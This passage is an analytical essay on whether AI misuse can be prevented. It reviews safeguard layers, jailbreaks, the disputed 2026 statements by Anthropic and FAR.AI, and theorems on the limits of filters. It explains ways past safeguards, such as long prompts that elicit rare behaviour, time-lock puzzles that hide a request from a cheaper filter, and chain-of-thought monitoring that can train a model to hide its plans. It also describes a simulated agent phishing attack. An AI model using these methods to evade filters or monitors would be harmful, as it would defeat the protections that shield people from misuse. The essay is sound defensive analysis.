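# Can AI misuse be prevented? Whether weak safeguards reflect a limit of the technology or a lack of investment

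## What the dispute is about

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example to break into computer networks, prepare an attack with a biological weapon, or make sexual images of children. The term excludes harm from a system's own errors, such as a chatbot giving a patient the wrong dose of a medicine. Companies that offer AI models to the public try to prevent misuse with technical safeguards, such as training models to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. People have kept finding ways past these safeguards, and specialists disagree about why. Some hold that nobody can fully secure a system able to answer almost any request, while others hold that most failures happen because companies did not install defences that already exist.

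### Systems without a list of functions

The dispute concerns general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research with advisers from 30 countries, uses this term for models and systems that perform many kinds of task, from writing text and code to producing images and operating a computer. Developers train these models instead of programming each task separately. They feed a network of simple connected units enormous amounts of text, images or sound, and a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, whenever the network makes a mistake. Users can then apply the finished model to any purpose they can describe in words.

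The developer of a language model cannot list everything it can do, test each function and remove any that people abuse, as the maker of a cash machine can. The knowledge that lets a model repair insecure code also lets it find the flaws in that code. Developers try to remove dangerous abilities by filtering the training data or by "unlearning", which is further training meant to suppress a subject. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering shows promise for broad fields of knowledge but less for narrow behaviours, while unlearning has proved hard to make last. Customers also pay for many of the abilities in question, especially strong coding. So developers mostly leave the ability in the model and try to control who can use it, and for what.

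The abilities that could be misused are now considerable. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A year earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each added safeguards to a new model because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that it would help someone make a biological weapon, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

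### One request on its way through

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic lists ransomware among the uses that the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model should always block.

The first safeguard is refusal training, which developers do before release. People rate the model's answers, and an algorithm rewards the kinds of answer they rated well, so the model learns to decline harmful requests. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to withstand them. But refusal is a learned tendency, not a fixed rule, and it can fail on input unlike the training examples. Developers need an example of a failure before they can train against it, so they are a step behind whoever finds the next one.

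When a request arrives, a smaller model called an input classifier estimates how likely the text is to be harmful, and the service blocks the request if the estimate is too high. The service can still respond to a blocked request. For example, Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its service would notify the user and pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

A request that passes the input classifier goes to the main model. Many current models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer, and a monitor can search these steps for signs of a harmful plan. But if developers train the model on what the monitor finds in these steps, Bengio and colleagues warn, the model may learn to leave out the suspicious ones and still produce the harmful answer. Other monitors read the numerical activity inside the network. An output classifier then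 checks the answer and can catch a harmful reply to a request that looked innocent.

Account monitoring works more slowly, and it is the only one of these layers that covers more than a single conversation. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, written when GPT-4 was still new, Ben Clifford of GovAI, an AI policy research institute, described the usual steps. A company flags a user whose requests its filters keep blocking, then sends a warning, temporarily reduces access or bans the account. This requires records, and with Fable 5 Anthropic began to keep customer data for 30 days. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company admitted that this change "carries real costs for us with customers". Some developers also restrict who may use a dangerous ability. OpenAI, for example, planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers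 before anyone else.

Engineers call this stacking of imperfect measures defence in depth. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten and their misses are independent, one request in a thousand gets through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If every request that gets past the first layer also gets past the other two, the figure stays at one in ten. Real systems lie somewhere between, and a capable attacker pushes them toward one in ten, because strange wording that gets past one layer may get past the next, and because the attacker can work on the layers one at a time. Bengio and colleagues point to research in which attacks built to break each layer got through several of them.

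### Jailbreaks, false positives and downloaded models

A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few harmful behaviours, while a universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a field. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, whose team has tested safeguards with most of the leading developers, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe. He is concerned with harmful projects that take many exchanges with a model, where a single lucky answer is of little use. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they give, their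 scope and their ease of use (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, 2026). Without such grading, readers can learn very little from a report that a model has been jailbroken.

Safeguards also produce false positives, which are harmless requests that get blocked. Every classifier has a threshold, and a developer who lowers it catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these a "safety margin", and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Requests to Fable 5 about virology, toxicology and molecular design are passed to another model, and Anthropic concedes that professionals cannot yet use Fable 5 for biological research. A chatbot that refused every request could not be misused, so judging a safeguard requires knowing how many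 harmless requests it blocks as well as how many attacks. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) therefore scores models on both.

Most of these layers depend on the model being closed, meaning that users can reach it only through its developer's service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, without the developer's classifiers or account monitoring. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but the user can remove this with further training, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

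### Two statements from the summer of 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 because of a US government order over a reported jailbreak. It wrote that day that it suspected perfect resistance to jailbreaks "is not currently possible for any model provider". Announcing the model's return on 30 June, it made the stronger claim that "it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust", and compared this to the way no ordinary software is immune to security flaws. Anthropic hedged both statements and offered no proof of either. It also had an interest in the point, since the government had just treated what the company regarded as one narrow jailbreak as grounds for stopping a product. But it did not conclude that safeguards are futile. It had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch, and said it aimed to make jailbreaks either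 narrow or very expensive, with monitoring to catch those that succeed.

A month later, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI published the sentence that now represents the other side: "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." It followed tests of four leading models, in which testers broke two for under $300 each and failed to break the other two. FAR.AI argues that every weakness the testers found belongs to a known class of attack, and that for each class, some other developer already runs a defence in a public product. It adds that the best safeguards took more than a year of steady investment but no scientific breakthrough, so a company whose model can be broken cheaply could have paid for better ones. FAR.AI has an interest too, because it was launching a minimum standard for safeguards that it hopes governments will use in procurement.

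That argument does not imply that a model can be made unbreakable. FAR.AI warns that it tried only a representative set of attacks and that a model which passes its tests "is not certified secure". Five days later, its chief executive, Adam Gleave, and Rich Barton-Cooper wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that the safeguards of leading developers "are not robust", but that a company that learns of a jailbreak can usually fix it. They were arguing for a safe channel through which researchers could report what they find.

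### What "prevented" can mean

The two statements contradict each other only if "prevented" has a single meaning, and people in this debate use it in at least three.

In the strictest sense, misuse is prevented when no attack ever works, which is what Anthropic means by "fully robust". No finite amount of testing can establish this, because a single successful attack would disprove it. FAR.AI concedes in its caveats that testing cannot provide a guarantee.

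In a second, economic sense, misuse is prevented when an attack costs more than the relevant attackers can pay. FAR.AI writes that "Every frontier AI model has a price to break", and developers can choose to raise that price. Whether it is high enough depends on who is attacking. FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak for either of the two strongest models would cost more than $14,000 to find, if one exists. That sum would deter a bored teenager but is a small expense for a criminal gang that expects a ransom in the millions. The estimate also assumes an attacker with FAR.AI's own toolkit and little expertise, so a skilled attacker could spend less. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can use it for almost nothing until the developer closes it.

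The third sense is that harm stays below a level society accepts. By this standard, how much a jailbreak matters depends on what it adds to an attacker's existing means. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a grave flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before any other tool could would have been dangerous, but the same output today adds nothing because every security scanner detects the flaw. Strong safeguards on one model may also do little to lower total harm if attackers switch to a less protected one, which is why FAR.AI worries about the least protected model within reach.

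A model can therefore pass in one sense and fail in another. GPT-4's safeguards were easy to get around, but Clifford judged that its benefits probably outweighed its harms, partly because it made too many factual mistakes to be much use in a cyberattack. He added that a single misuse of a much stronger model, such as to build a biological weapon, could be catastrophic. For such harms, the acceptable number of successful misuses is close to zero, so the third sense becomes nearly as demanding as the first.

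No one yet has a settled way to set the accepted level of risk. Bengio and colleagues found that AI companies' safety frameworks lack clear methods for defining how much risk is acceptable. In June, Anthropic argued that its safeguards reduced the risks of Fable 5 to those of models already on the market. That comparison is reasonable for a single release but works poorly over many, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the same concern about open-weight models, where small increases in risk can add up even if each looks tolerable. For biological misuse, the GovAI technical report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way even to judge whether a safeguard is effective.

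### What "intractable" can mean

People who doubt that misuse can be prevented often call the problem intractable, a word that also has a technical meaning. In computer science, a problem is intractable if no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Trying every setting of n on-off switches, for example, takes 2ⁿ attempts, which is about a million for 20 switches and a 31-digit number for 100. One slow method does not make a problem intractable, because a faster one might exist. Showing that a problem is intractable requires a proof that covers all algorithms, including those nobody has invented, and such proofs usually rest on unproved assumptions. Intractability also concerns the worst case, so many instances of an intractable problem may be easy.

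In ordinary speech, "intractable" means too hard to solve with the money, people and methods at hand. *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a magazine article, used the word this way when it warned that the openness of downloadable models "may present an intractable problem". It based the warning on what attackers had managed to do, not on a mathematical proof.

Evidence for one sense does not settle the other. A proof that no efficient filter can catch every harmful request would not rule out a filter that misses one in a million, with the misses too hard for most attackers to find. Nor does a long record of broken defences establish whether the next one will hold. AI Frontiers could therefore write, without contradiction, that perfect robustness "might prove impossible" and that careful engineering and monitoring can make closed models meaningfully secure.

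The remaining disagreement is about how far weak safeguards are what FAR.AI calls a "choice". Its tests show that some developers left out defences that others were already running, and Anthropic's remark about full robustness does not excuse those omissions. But the tests used known kinds of attack on closed models, so they don't show whether a company that installed every known defence could put new attacks beyond the reach of a skilled and well-funded group, or how many harmless requests it would have to block to do so.

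## Mathematical results on what safeguards cannot do

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that full robustness is probably impossible, but it offered no proof. Since 2023, computer scientists have proved several theorems that suggest the same conclusion. Each theorem covers an idealised version of a single safeguard, such as refusal training or a filter, and holds only under conditions that a real product may not meet. Most disagreement about these results is about those conditions.

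### A behaviour that training makes rare

Refusal training lowers the probability of a harmful answer, but usually not to zero. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under their assumptions, a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour whose probability remains above zero.

They start from the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible text, and they write this probability as a mixture of two sources:

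P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here P₋ is a source of ill-behaved text, P₊ is a source of well-behaved text, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved source before any prompt. If α is one in a million, for example, unprompted text comes from the ill-behaved source one time in a million. The formula by itself requires few assumptions, because a model learns from many kinds of text and those kinds can always be divided into two groups.

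The substantial assumptions concern how the two sources differ. Whatever the prompt, the ill-behaved source's sentences must average no more than some negative number γ on a scale from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). This source must also stay distinguishable from the other one. Suppose it writes a text sentence by sentence, and each new sentence's probability under P₋ is divided by its probability under P₊. The natural logarithm of that ratio must average more than a fixed number β, however long the text already is.

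The proof then needs little more than Bayes' rule, the formula for updating odds on new evidence. A prompt is evidence about which source is writing. After a prompt s, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved source are

α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

Now let the ill-behaved source write n sentences. Over all the texts it might write, the logarithm of the second fraction averages more than βn, so at least one text must exceed βn. A user who submits that text as a prompt multiplies the odds by more than e^(βn). Since this factor grows exponentially with n, it eventually outweighs any α above zero. Wolf and colleagues conclude that a prompt of

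(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences is enough to push the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, where ε is as small a margin as one likes.

If the odds of the ill-behaved source start at one in a million and β is 1, each sentence multiplies them by e, about 2.72. After 10 sentences the source has a weight of about 2%. After 14 its weight is slightly over half, and after 19 it is over 99%. (The general formula gives 20 sentences for an ε of 0.01.) If a developer then trains the model until the behaviour is a thousand times rarer, the user needs only seven more sentences, because the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of the rarity.

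Some common precautions also make the required prompt longer but don't block it. If the developer places its own safety instructions ahead of the user's text, the required length grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, each refusal adds well-behaved text that makes misbehavior less likely, so the user has to write more. If the service samples several answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the bound on the prompt's length grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples.

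Wolf and colleagues also tried to measure these quantities in Meta's Llama models. Nobody can extract the ill-behaved source from a real model, so they trained a copy of the model to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. They estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30, which means starting odds between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion, and β at 5 to 20. With values like these, a handful of sentences is enough to make the model behave badly. They calculated about three sentences for Llama 2 13B chat, and its behaviour did change at roughly that length. β was about five times smaller in the version of the model without refusal training. They conjecture that training may make a bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

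These results give a developer only limited information about misuse. The experiments tested "agreeableness" and hostility to immigration, attitudes that a model can express in one sentence, and the theorem guarantees only that the next sentence will be bad. Someone who wants working ransomware needs many correct sentences in a row, from a model that has the skill to write them. Wolf and colleagues remark that the argument would carry over to longer blocks of text, with different values of α and β, but they did not measure those values.

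The theorem also covers only the model itself, without any safeguards around it. The prompt whose existence it guarantees is a run of ill-behaved text, which a classifier in front of the model might catch. Capping prompt length would also help in principle, although current models accept prompts as long as books. If the two sources become harder to tell apart as the text grows, β shrinks and the bound no longer holds in this form.

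### Judging an output by its meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes filters outside the model that look for listed words or patterns from those that judge what a text means or does. Companies mostly want the second kind, since a harmful text can avoid any list of words. The paper argues that such judgement is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

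Their argument concerns computer programs, which chatbots now write in great quantity. A perfect filter would block every program that does harm when run and allow all others. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out such a filter. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

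A perfect harm detector cannot exist because it would solve Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program finishes or runs forever. For any program A, one could write a new program that runs A in a sealed simulation and then, if A finishes, erases the user's disk. The new program does harm exactly when A finishes, so checking it with the detector would reveal whether A finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs, because one could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

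Undecidability, like intractability, concerns the worst case, so it does not settle whether safeguards can work in practice. Every algorithm must fail on some program, but attackers may still struggle to find one that is both hard to judge and useful to them. The same theorem applies to antivirus software, which has been useful, though imperfect, for decades.

A filter can also avoid the theorem's limit if it doesn't have to classify every program as harmless or harmful. An algorithm can sort programs into "harmless", "harmful" and "unsure", and a company can block the unsure ones along with the harmful ones. Compilers for some programming languages already do something similar. They reject every program that they cannot show to be free of certain errors, including some that have none. A filter that works this way never lets a harmful program through, but it also blocks some harmless ones,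 and their number cannot be estimated from Rice's theorem.

Excluding those outputs can itself reduce safety. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) places the argument within a more general theorem on when a judge of outputs can be exact, and examines what follows if the excluded outputs are needed for safety. For example, a filter that blocks every program it cannot confirm is safe would block one that a security team wants for testing its own network.

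Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem "does not technically apply" to real systems, because real computers have limited memory and chatbots have limits on what they read and write. On a machine with n bits of memory, one could in principle run a program until it either stops or returns to an earlier state. This makes the problem decidable, although the machine has 2ⁿ possible states, so nobody could carry out the check for a realistic n. They answer that people still find it hard to verify what programs do, as malware detection shows. That is true, but it is an observation about practice and does not follow from the theorem. The theorem also applies only to programs, so it does not cover a recipe for a nerve agent.

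They prove a second theorem to deal with real limits on length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, that the user may know how to reverse it, and that the filter sees only the output. For any acceptable output x and any forbidden output y, some reversible code turns y into x, so x might be y in disguise. A filter that has to block forbidden content in every disguise must therefore block x. Since x could be any acceptable output, the filter must block everything unless the policy forbids nothing.

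The proof is correct, but it uses an odd standard, under which even a birthday greeting is suspect because it could stand for something terrible in a code that two people have agreed on. A filter that checks the request as well as the answer has access to the instruction to use a code, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not apply to such filters. They did not consider monitors that read the model's internal activity. In practice, a user who does not already know the answer cannot design a code that turns it into a greeting, and has to use a general method such as encryption. Encrypted text normally looks like noise, which a service could refuse to send.

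Glukhov and colleagues still recommend safeguards, specifically the methods that computer security uses for problems without a complete solution, such as access controls and user monitoring. They also argue that a user can get around filters without any code by splitting a harmful task into harmless questions. This argument does not depend on computability, and the next section discusses it.

### Filters with less time than the model

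Companies run filters on every request, so they want them to be much cheaper than the main model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied the consequences of using these cheaper filters. They also argue that there is a reason in principle to assume the filter is weaker than the model. A company could use an equally capable filter in place of the model, and would then have to worry about whether the filter was safe.

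Their main theorem is that, if time-lock puzzles exist, then for any varied source of innocent prompts one can build a model and a source of malicious prompts where the malicious prompts get harmful answers from the model, but no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell them from the innocent ones.

A time-lock puzzle keeps a message unreadable until some time has passed. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the best-known version in 1996. The maker multiplies two large prime numbers to get n, chooses a starting number r, and asks for the result of squaring r repeatedly, t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n at each step. As far as anyone knows, a solver who doesn't know the two primes must do all t squarings one after another. Extra computers do not help, because each squaring depends on the result of the one before.

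The maker has a shortcut because they know the primes. Suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so that n is 77, with r = 2 and t = 10. A solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker can compute (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and Euler's theorem lets the maker replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by 60, which is 4. So the answer is 2⁴ = 16. A solver would soon notice the repeating pattern in numbers this small, but there is no usable pattern when the primes have hundreds of digits. The maker's shortcut still takes a fraction of a second with primes that large, even if t is in the billions.

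Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide a request:

1. The malicious user makes a puzzle and, thanks to the shortcut, knows the solution at once.
2. The user encrypts a harmful request with the solution as the key. After some mathematical tidying, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random digits.
3. A language model normally chooses each next word by a random draw among likely words. The user lets an ordinary model write an innocent-looking prompt, but uses the string of digits in place of the random draws. To anyone who cannot solve the puzzle, the prompt looks like all the others.
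4. The target model works backwards from the prompt to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

Suppose the filter may spend a tenth of a second on each prompt, the model may spend twenty seconds, and the puzzle takes ten seconds of squaring. The filter runs out of time after 1% of the squarings, without producing any useful information about the solution, while the model solves the puzzle with ten seconds to spare. If the company gives the filter twelve seconds, it catches this prompt, but the user can make the next puzzle last fifteen. The theorem stops applying only when the filter may run for about as long as the model, and the company is then paying for something like a second model.

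In two further versions, the malicious user and the model share a secret key, or the model has a public key and only the model holds the matching private key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, even a filter that can run much longer than the model fails in these versions. Both require a model that cooperates with attackers, for instance because someone tampered with its training. Ball and colleagues also consider filters that edit a prompt instead of rejecting it, and connect the limits of these filters to watermarking. If a hidden mark in a text can survive a certain kind of editing, a hidden request can survive it too.

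Ball and colleagues also prove a result about output filters that sounds stronger. For any model, it is possible to construct a second model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model does. The construction hides a message in the output behind a puzzle so long that no efficient algorithm could solve it, and lets "nature" decide afterwards that the output was harmful. Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are easy to build wherever harm is easy to recognise, so they have in mind harder cases, such as a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

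This output theorem has little to do with deliberate misuse. In the construction, the user who receives the output cannot solve the puzzle either, so they could not use a weapons recipe hidden behind it. The theorem is more relevant to the worry that a model's advice will do damage nobody foresaw.

Ball and colleagues admit that their models' behavior is contrived. No ordinary chatbot reconstructs the random draws behind a prompt and spends ten seconds squaring numbers to uncover the user's actual request. They defend the result with precedents from cryptography, where weaknesses that looked artificial have repeatedly led to real attacks. They cite a programming flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity until a thief used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016.

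The Ethereum precedent is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it is not a close match. The contract already contained the flaw before the theft, while somebody would first have to build the model that Ball and colleagues describe. The imbalance between model and filter does apply to ordinary systems, though. A model that can work on a prompt for longer than its filter can will sometimes find a meaning that the filter missed, even when the prompt contains no puzzle.

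The theorems also cover only filters that sit outside the model and cannot inspect it. Ball and colleagues conclude that judgement has to be part of the model. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity would have access to that activity while the model decrypts the request. Even an ordinary output filter might do well against the malicious prompts in the main theorem, because the harmful answers to those prompts are not disguised.

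### Editing dangerous prompts and leaving safe ones alone

A company could rewrite a suspicious prompt into something harmless, instead of blocking it, and pass the new version to the model. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proved that no such rewriter can be continuous, utility-preserving and complete at once. A rewriter is continuous if small changes to a prompt lead to small changes in the rewritten version, utility-preserving if it leaves every safe prompt unchanged, and complete if every rewritten prompt is safe.

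A one-dimensional example shows the whole idea. Suppose prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, a prompt's position is its danger score, and every prompt below 0.5 counts as safe. The rewriter must leave safe prompts unchanged, including 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. If it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, because it cannot move 0.5 while leaving prompts arbitrarily close to it in place. It therefore lets 0.5 through, even though 0.5 does not count as safe.

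For the general proof, let f be a continuous danger score on a space of prompts, let τ be the threshold, and let D be a continuous rewriter. A prompt is safe if its score is strictly below τ. The space must contain both safe and unsafe prompts, and it must be connected, meaning that it does not split into separate pieces. It must also be Hausdorff, a mild condition that lets one separate any two points. Because D is continuous, the set of prompts it leaves unchanged is closed, so if a sequence of unchanged prompts approaches some point, D leaves that point unchanged too. This set contains the whole safe region, so it also contains every point on that region's edge. The safe region is open because f is continuous. In a connected space, a set that is neither empty nor the whole space cannot be both open and closed, so the safe region has at least one edge point z that does not belong to it.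 Since f(z) = τ and D(z) = z, D leaves unchanged a prompt that is not strictly safe.

Bhatt and colleagues checked the full theory by computer in the proof language Lean, so there is no reason to doubt the deduction. But the prompt that gets through scores exactly at the threshold, and they write that the theorem is "true but harmless" if behaviour at the threshold is benign. A company could set the threshold so low that even the worst response there is only slightly tactless.

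They therefore add two stronger results. First, if the danger score and the rewriter's output can change only so fast as the prompt changes, prompts near z also stay near the threshold after rewriting. Second, if danger rises more steeply in some direction than the rewriter can push it down, a whole region of prompts stays above the threshold. The second result requires the score to be much steeper in some directions than in those along which the rewriter moves prompts. Where the score is equally steep in both, the region is empty.

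Refusal breaks the continuity condition. Bhatt and colleagues show that their theorem needs continuity with the example of a rewriter on the line from 0 to 1 that leaves everything below 0.5 unchanged and sends everything else to 0. This rewriter is complete and preserves every safe prompt. It is not continuous, because two nearby prompts on either side of 0.5 end up far apart, but users and companies have no reason to mind that.

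They list many defences that the theorem does not cover: safety training, changes to the model's architecture, blocklists and classifiers that give a yes-or-no verdict, filters on outputs, combinations of several defences, human review, thresholds that adapt, and systems whose classifiers may reject or redirect a request. The list therefore includes both a classifier that simply refuses and an arrangement like Anthropic's, which passes a blocked request to an older model. Most of the classifiers that companies use in production, whose test results are discussed later, also fall outside the theorem.

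Prompts are made of words, which are discrete, so a reader might object that an argument based on continuity doesn't apply to them. Bhatt and colleagues reply with a version for finite sets, in which a rewriter that preserves safe prompts and makes everything safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. The result is correct, but merging prompts is hardly a defect. A service that replaces every dangerous request with the same harmless one does this, and they describe the loss of information as the mechanism by which such a defence works.

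Their experiments fit the same reading. They scored prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, on a grid that varied how indirect a request was and how much authority it claimed. Of the 82 filled cells, 66 were above the danger threshold. When they simulated a discontinuous rewriter, which could jump up to eight cells at a time, no cell stayed above the threshold. A smooth rewriter left 68 cells unsafe, but they had designed it to move prompts almost sideways, at 89.5 degrees to the direction in which danger falls fastest. For GPT-5 Mini, they found no cell above the same threshold, so the theorem did not apply.

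### Two later attempts to go further

The filters and rewriters discussed so far sit outside the model, but Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, add a theorem about refusal inside it. They treat a prompt as a long list of numbers, which is how a network processes it, and ask whether someone could nudge those numbers so that the model still recognises the harmful meaning but moves from refusing towards answering. They call such nudges refusal-escape directions. In a model without them, the decision to refuse would depend only on the harmful meaning it recognised.

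Chen and colleagues show that these directions split exactly into contributions from the parts of the network. Some contributions come from fixed parts of the design, such as the steps that rescale the numbers and the connections that carry them past a layer. Unless certain exact conditions hold, these contributions are nonzero almost everywhere in the region under study. The parts of the network that learn would have to cancel them, but those parts also produce the helpful answers to harmless questions. This leads to the trade-off between safety and usefulness that the paper describes, if its assumptions hold.

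Those assumptions are strong. The theorem assumes that, near a harmful prompt, a well-defined set of directions captures everything that affects how the model represents the harmful meaning, and that all the relevant quantities vary smoothly. It also deals with infinitely small changes to numbers, whereas a user can only type words. It sets no lower limit on the size of these directions or on how much usefulness the cancellation would sacrifice, so a nonzero value may still be tiny. Still, the theorem makes it harder to assume that moving the safeguard into the model, as Ball and colleagues recommend, would remove the flaws of outside filters.

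Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that if training only makes harmful answers rarer, and a filter can query the model only a limited number of times, a "harm floor" remains, which is a rate of harmful answers that more filtering does not bring to zero. In their experiments, a filter drew up to 64 answers from a model and picked the one that looked least risky. For the small model Llama 3.2 3B, the rate of harmful answers fell from 42% with one draw to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For the much larger Nemotron 3 Super, the rates at the same numbers of draws were 24%, 12% and 9%.

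This is weak support for a floor. Dutt and colleagues labelled answers as harmful using keyword rules, which looked for things like technical hacking terms or step-by-step wording, and nobody checked the labels. Some of their prompts had an educational or analytical framing, and a legitimate lesson on network security contains those words too. Every answer to such a prompt may be labelled harmful, in which case no filter could bring the rate to zero. If each answer from the larger model had an independent 24% chance of being harmful, a filter that could recognise harmful answers would fail only when all 16 draws were harmful, which would happen less than once in a billion times. A rate of 12% suggests either that the same prompts repeatedly produced flagged answers, or that the filter's score missed what the labels caught.

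The theory also has a gap. The filters in the experiments had to choose one of the answers they had drawn. A filter that can return a fixed refusal whenever all the drawn answers look bad, or every time, can make the rate of harmful answers as low as its owner likes, but it becomes less useful. One of the paper's theorems gives a lower limit that is inversely proportional to the number of queries, so it is not a fixed floor either. Dutt and colleagues caution that their measured floors are not definitive lower bounds for all safety mechanisms.

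### Perfection and price

None of these theorems covers a complete service with a trained model, classifiers on its inputs and outputs, and account monitoring. Wolf and colleagues study a model with no classifiers. Ball and colleagues begin with a model that already answers some harmful prompts and ask whether a filter can spot them in time. The output theorem of Glukhov and colleagues assumes that the filter cannot see the user's request, and Bhatt and colleagues do not let the safeguard refuse. The results cannot be combined to show that a complete service must fail, because each proof relies on the absence of some layer that another one studies, and a prompt that defeats one layer in theory may be easily caught by the next.

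The four main results all rule out perfect safeguards under stated conditions, but none estimates how much money or effort an attack takes. Wolf and colleagues come closest by bounding the length of a prompt, but they do not estimate the work of finding one that also gets past a classifier and yields something useful. If some attack exists both against a model that testers break for under $300 and against one that they fail to break after spending far more, an existence proof applies equally to both. If "prevented" means "too expensive for the attackers we expect", the theorems do not settle whether misuse can be prevented, and the answer has to come from tests.

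## Requests whose harm depends on context

A security consultant pastes the code of a hospital's booking system into a chatbot and asks it to list any flaws that would let an outsider read patient records. A criminal who has stolen the code sends the same request, word for word. The consultant wants to repair the system and the criminal wants to break into it, but the same answer would be most useful to both.

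A safeguard that reads only the text must treat a consultant and a criminal alike if they send the same request. Most theorems about filters assume that the filter has too little time or must meet some condition such as continuity. Here even a filter with unlimited computing power would fail, because the request doesn't contain the information it needs. Asking users to state their purpose adds little, since the criminal can claim to be a consultant. Much of biology, chemistry and computer security is what specialists call "dual use", meaning that the knowledge can serve both harmless and harmful ends.

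### Narayanan and Kapoor on models and settings

The best-known version of this argument is *AI safety is not a model property*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary note about a project deadline, because the harm comes from the linked page or attached file, which the attacker never has to show the model. To avoid writing phishing emails, a model would therefore have to refuse to write emails at all.

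They give other examples of requests whose harm depends on context. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask concerns synthetic biology in general. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. They conclude that defences against misuse "must primarily be located outside models", where attackers use the output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the email.

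They acknowledge a few exceptions, such as sexual abuse images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They first counted intimate images made without consent as another exception, then corrected themselves, because a model cannot determine whether the person shown has agreed. But they added that a developer can reasonably refuse to make any nude images, and that many do, since this inconveniences honest users far less than a refusal to write emails would. So when harmful and harmless requests cannot be separated by their text, whether to allow or block the whole group depends on how valuable the harmless ones are.

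Parts of the essay are out of date. It played down the risk from biological advice, arguing that the information was already online and the hard steps were in the laboratory. By 2025, three leading developers could no longer rule out that risk for their own new models.

Models also receive more context than they did in 2024, because many now work as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as email and a web browser. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a simulated phishing attack that an agent conducts from start to finish. The agent drafts the email at message 14 and moves to send it at message 25. It then collects the passwords that come back, logs in, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. By then, the task is clearly not marketing. To keep a model from seeing the whole attack, an attacker has to do more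 of the work without it.

### Harmless parts of a harmful task

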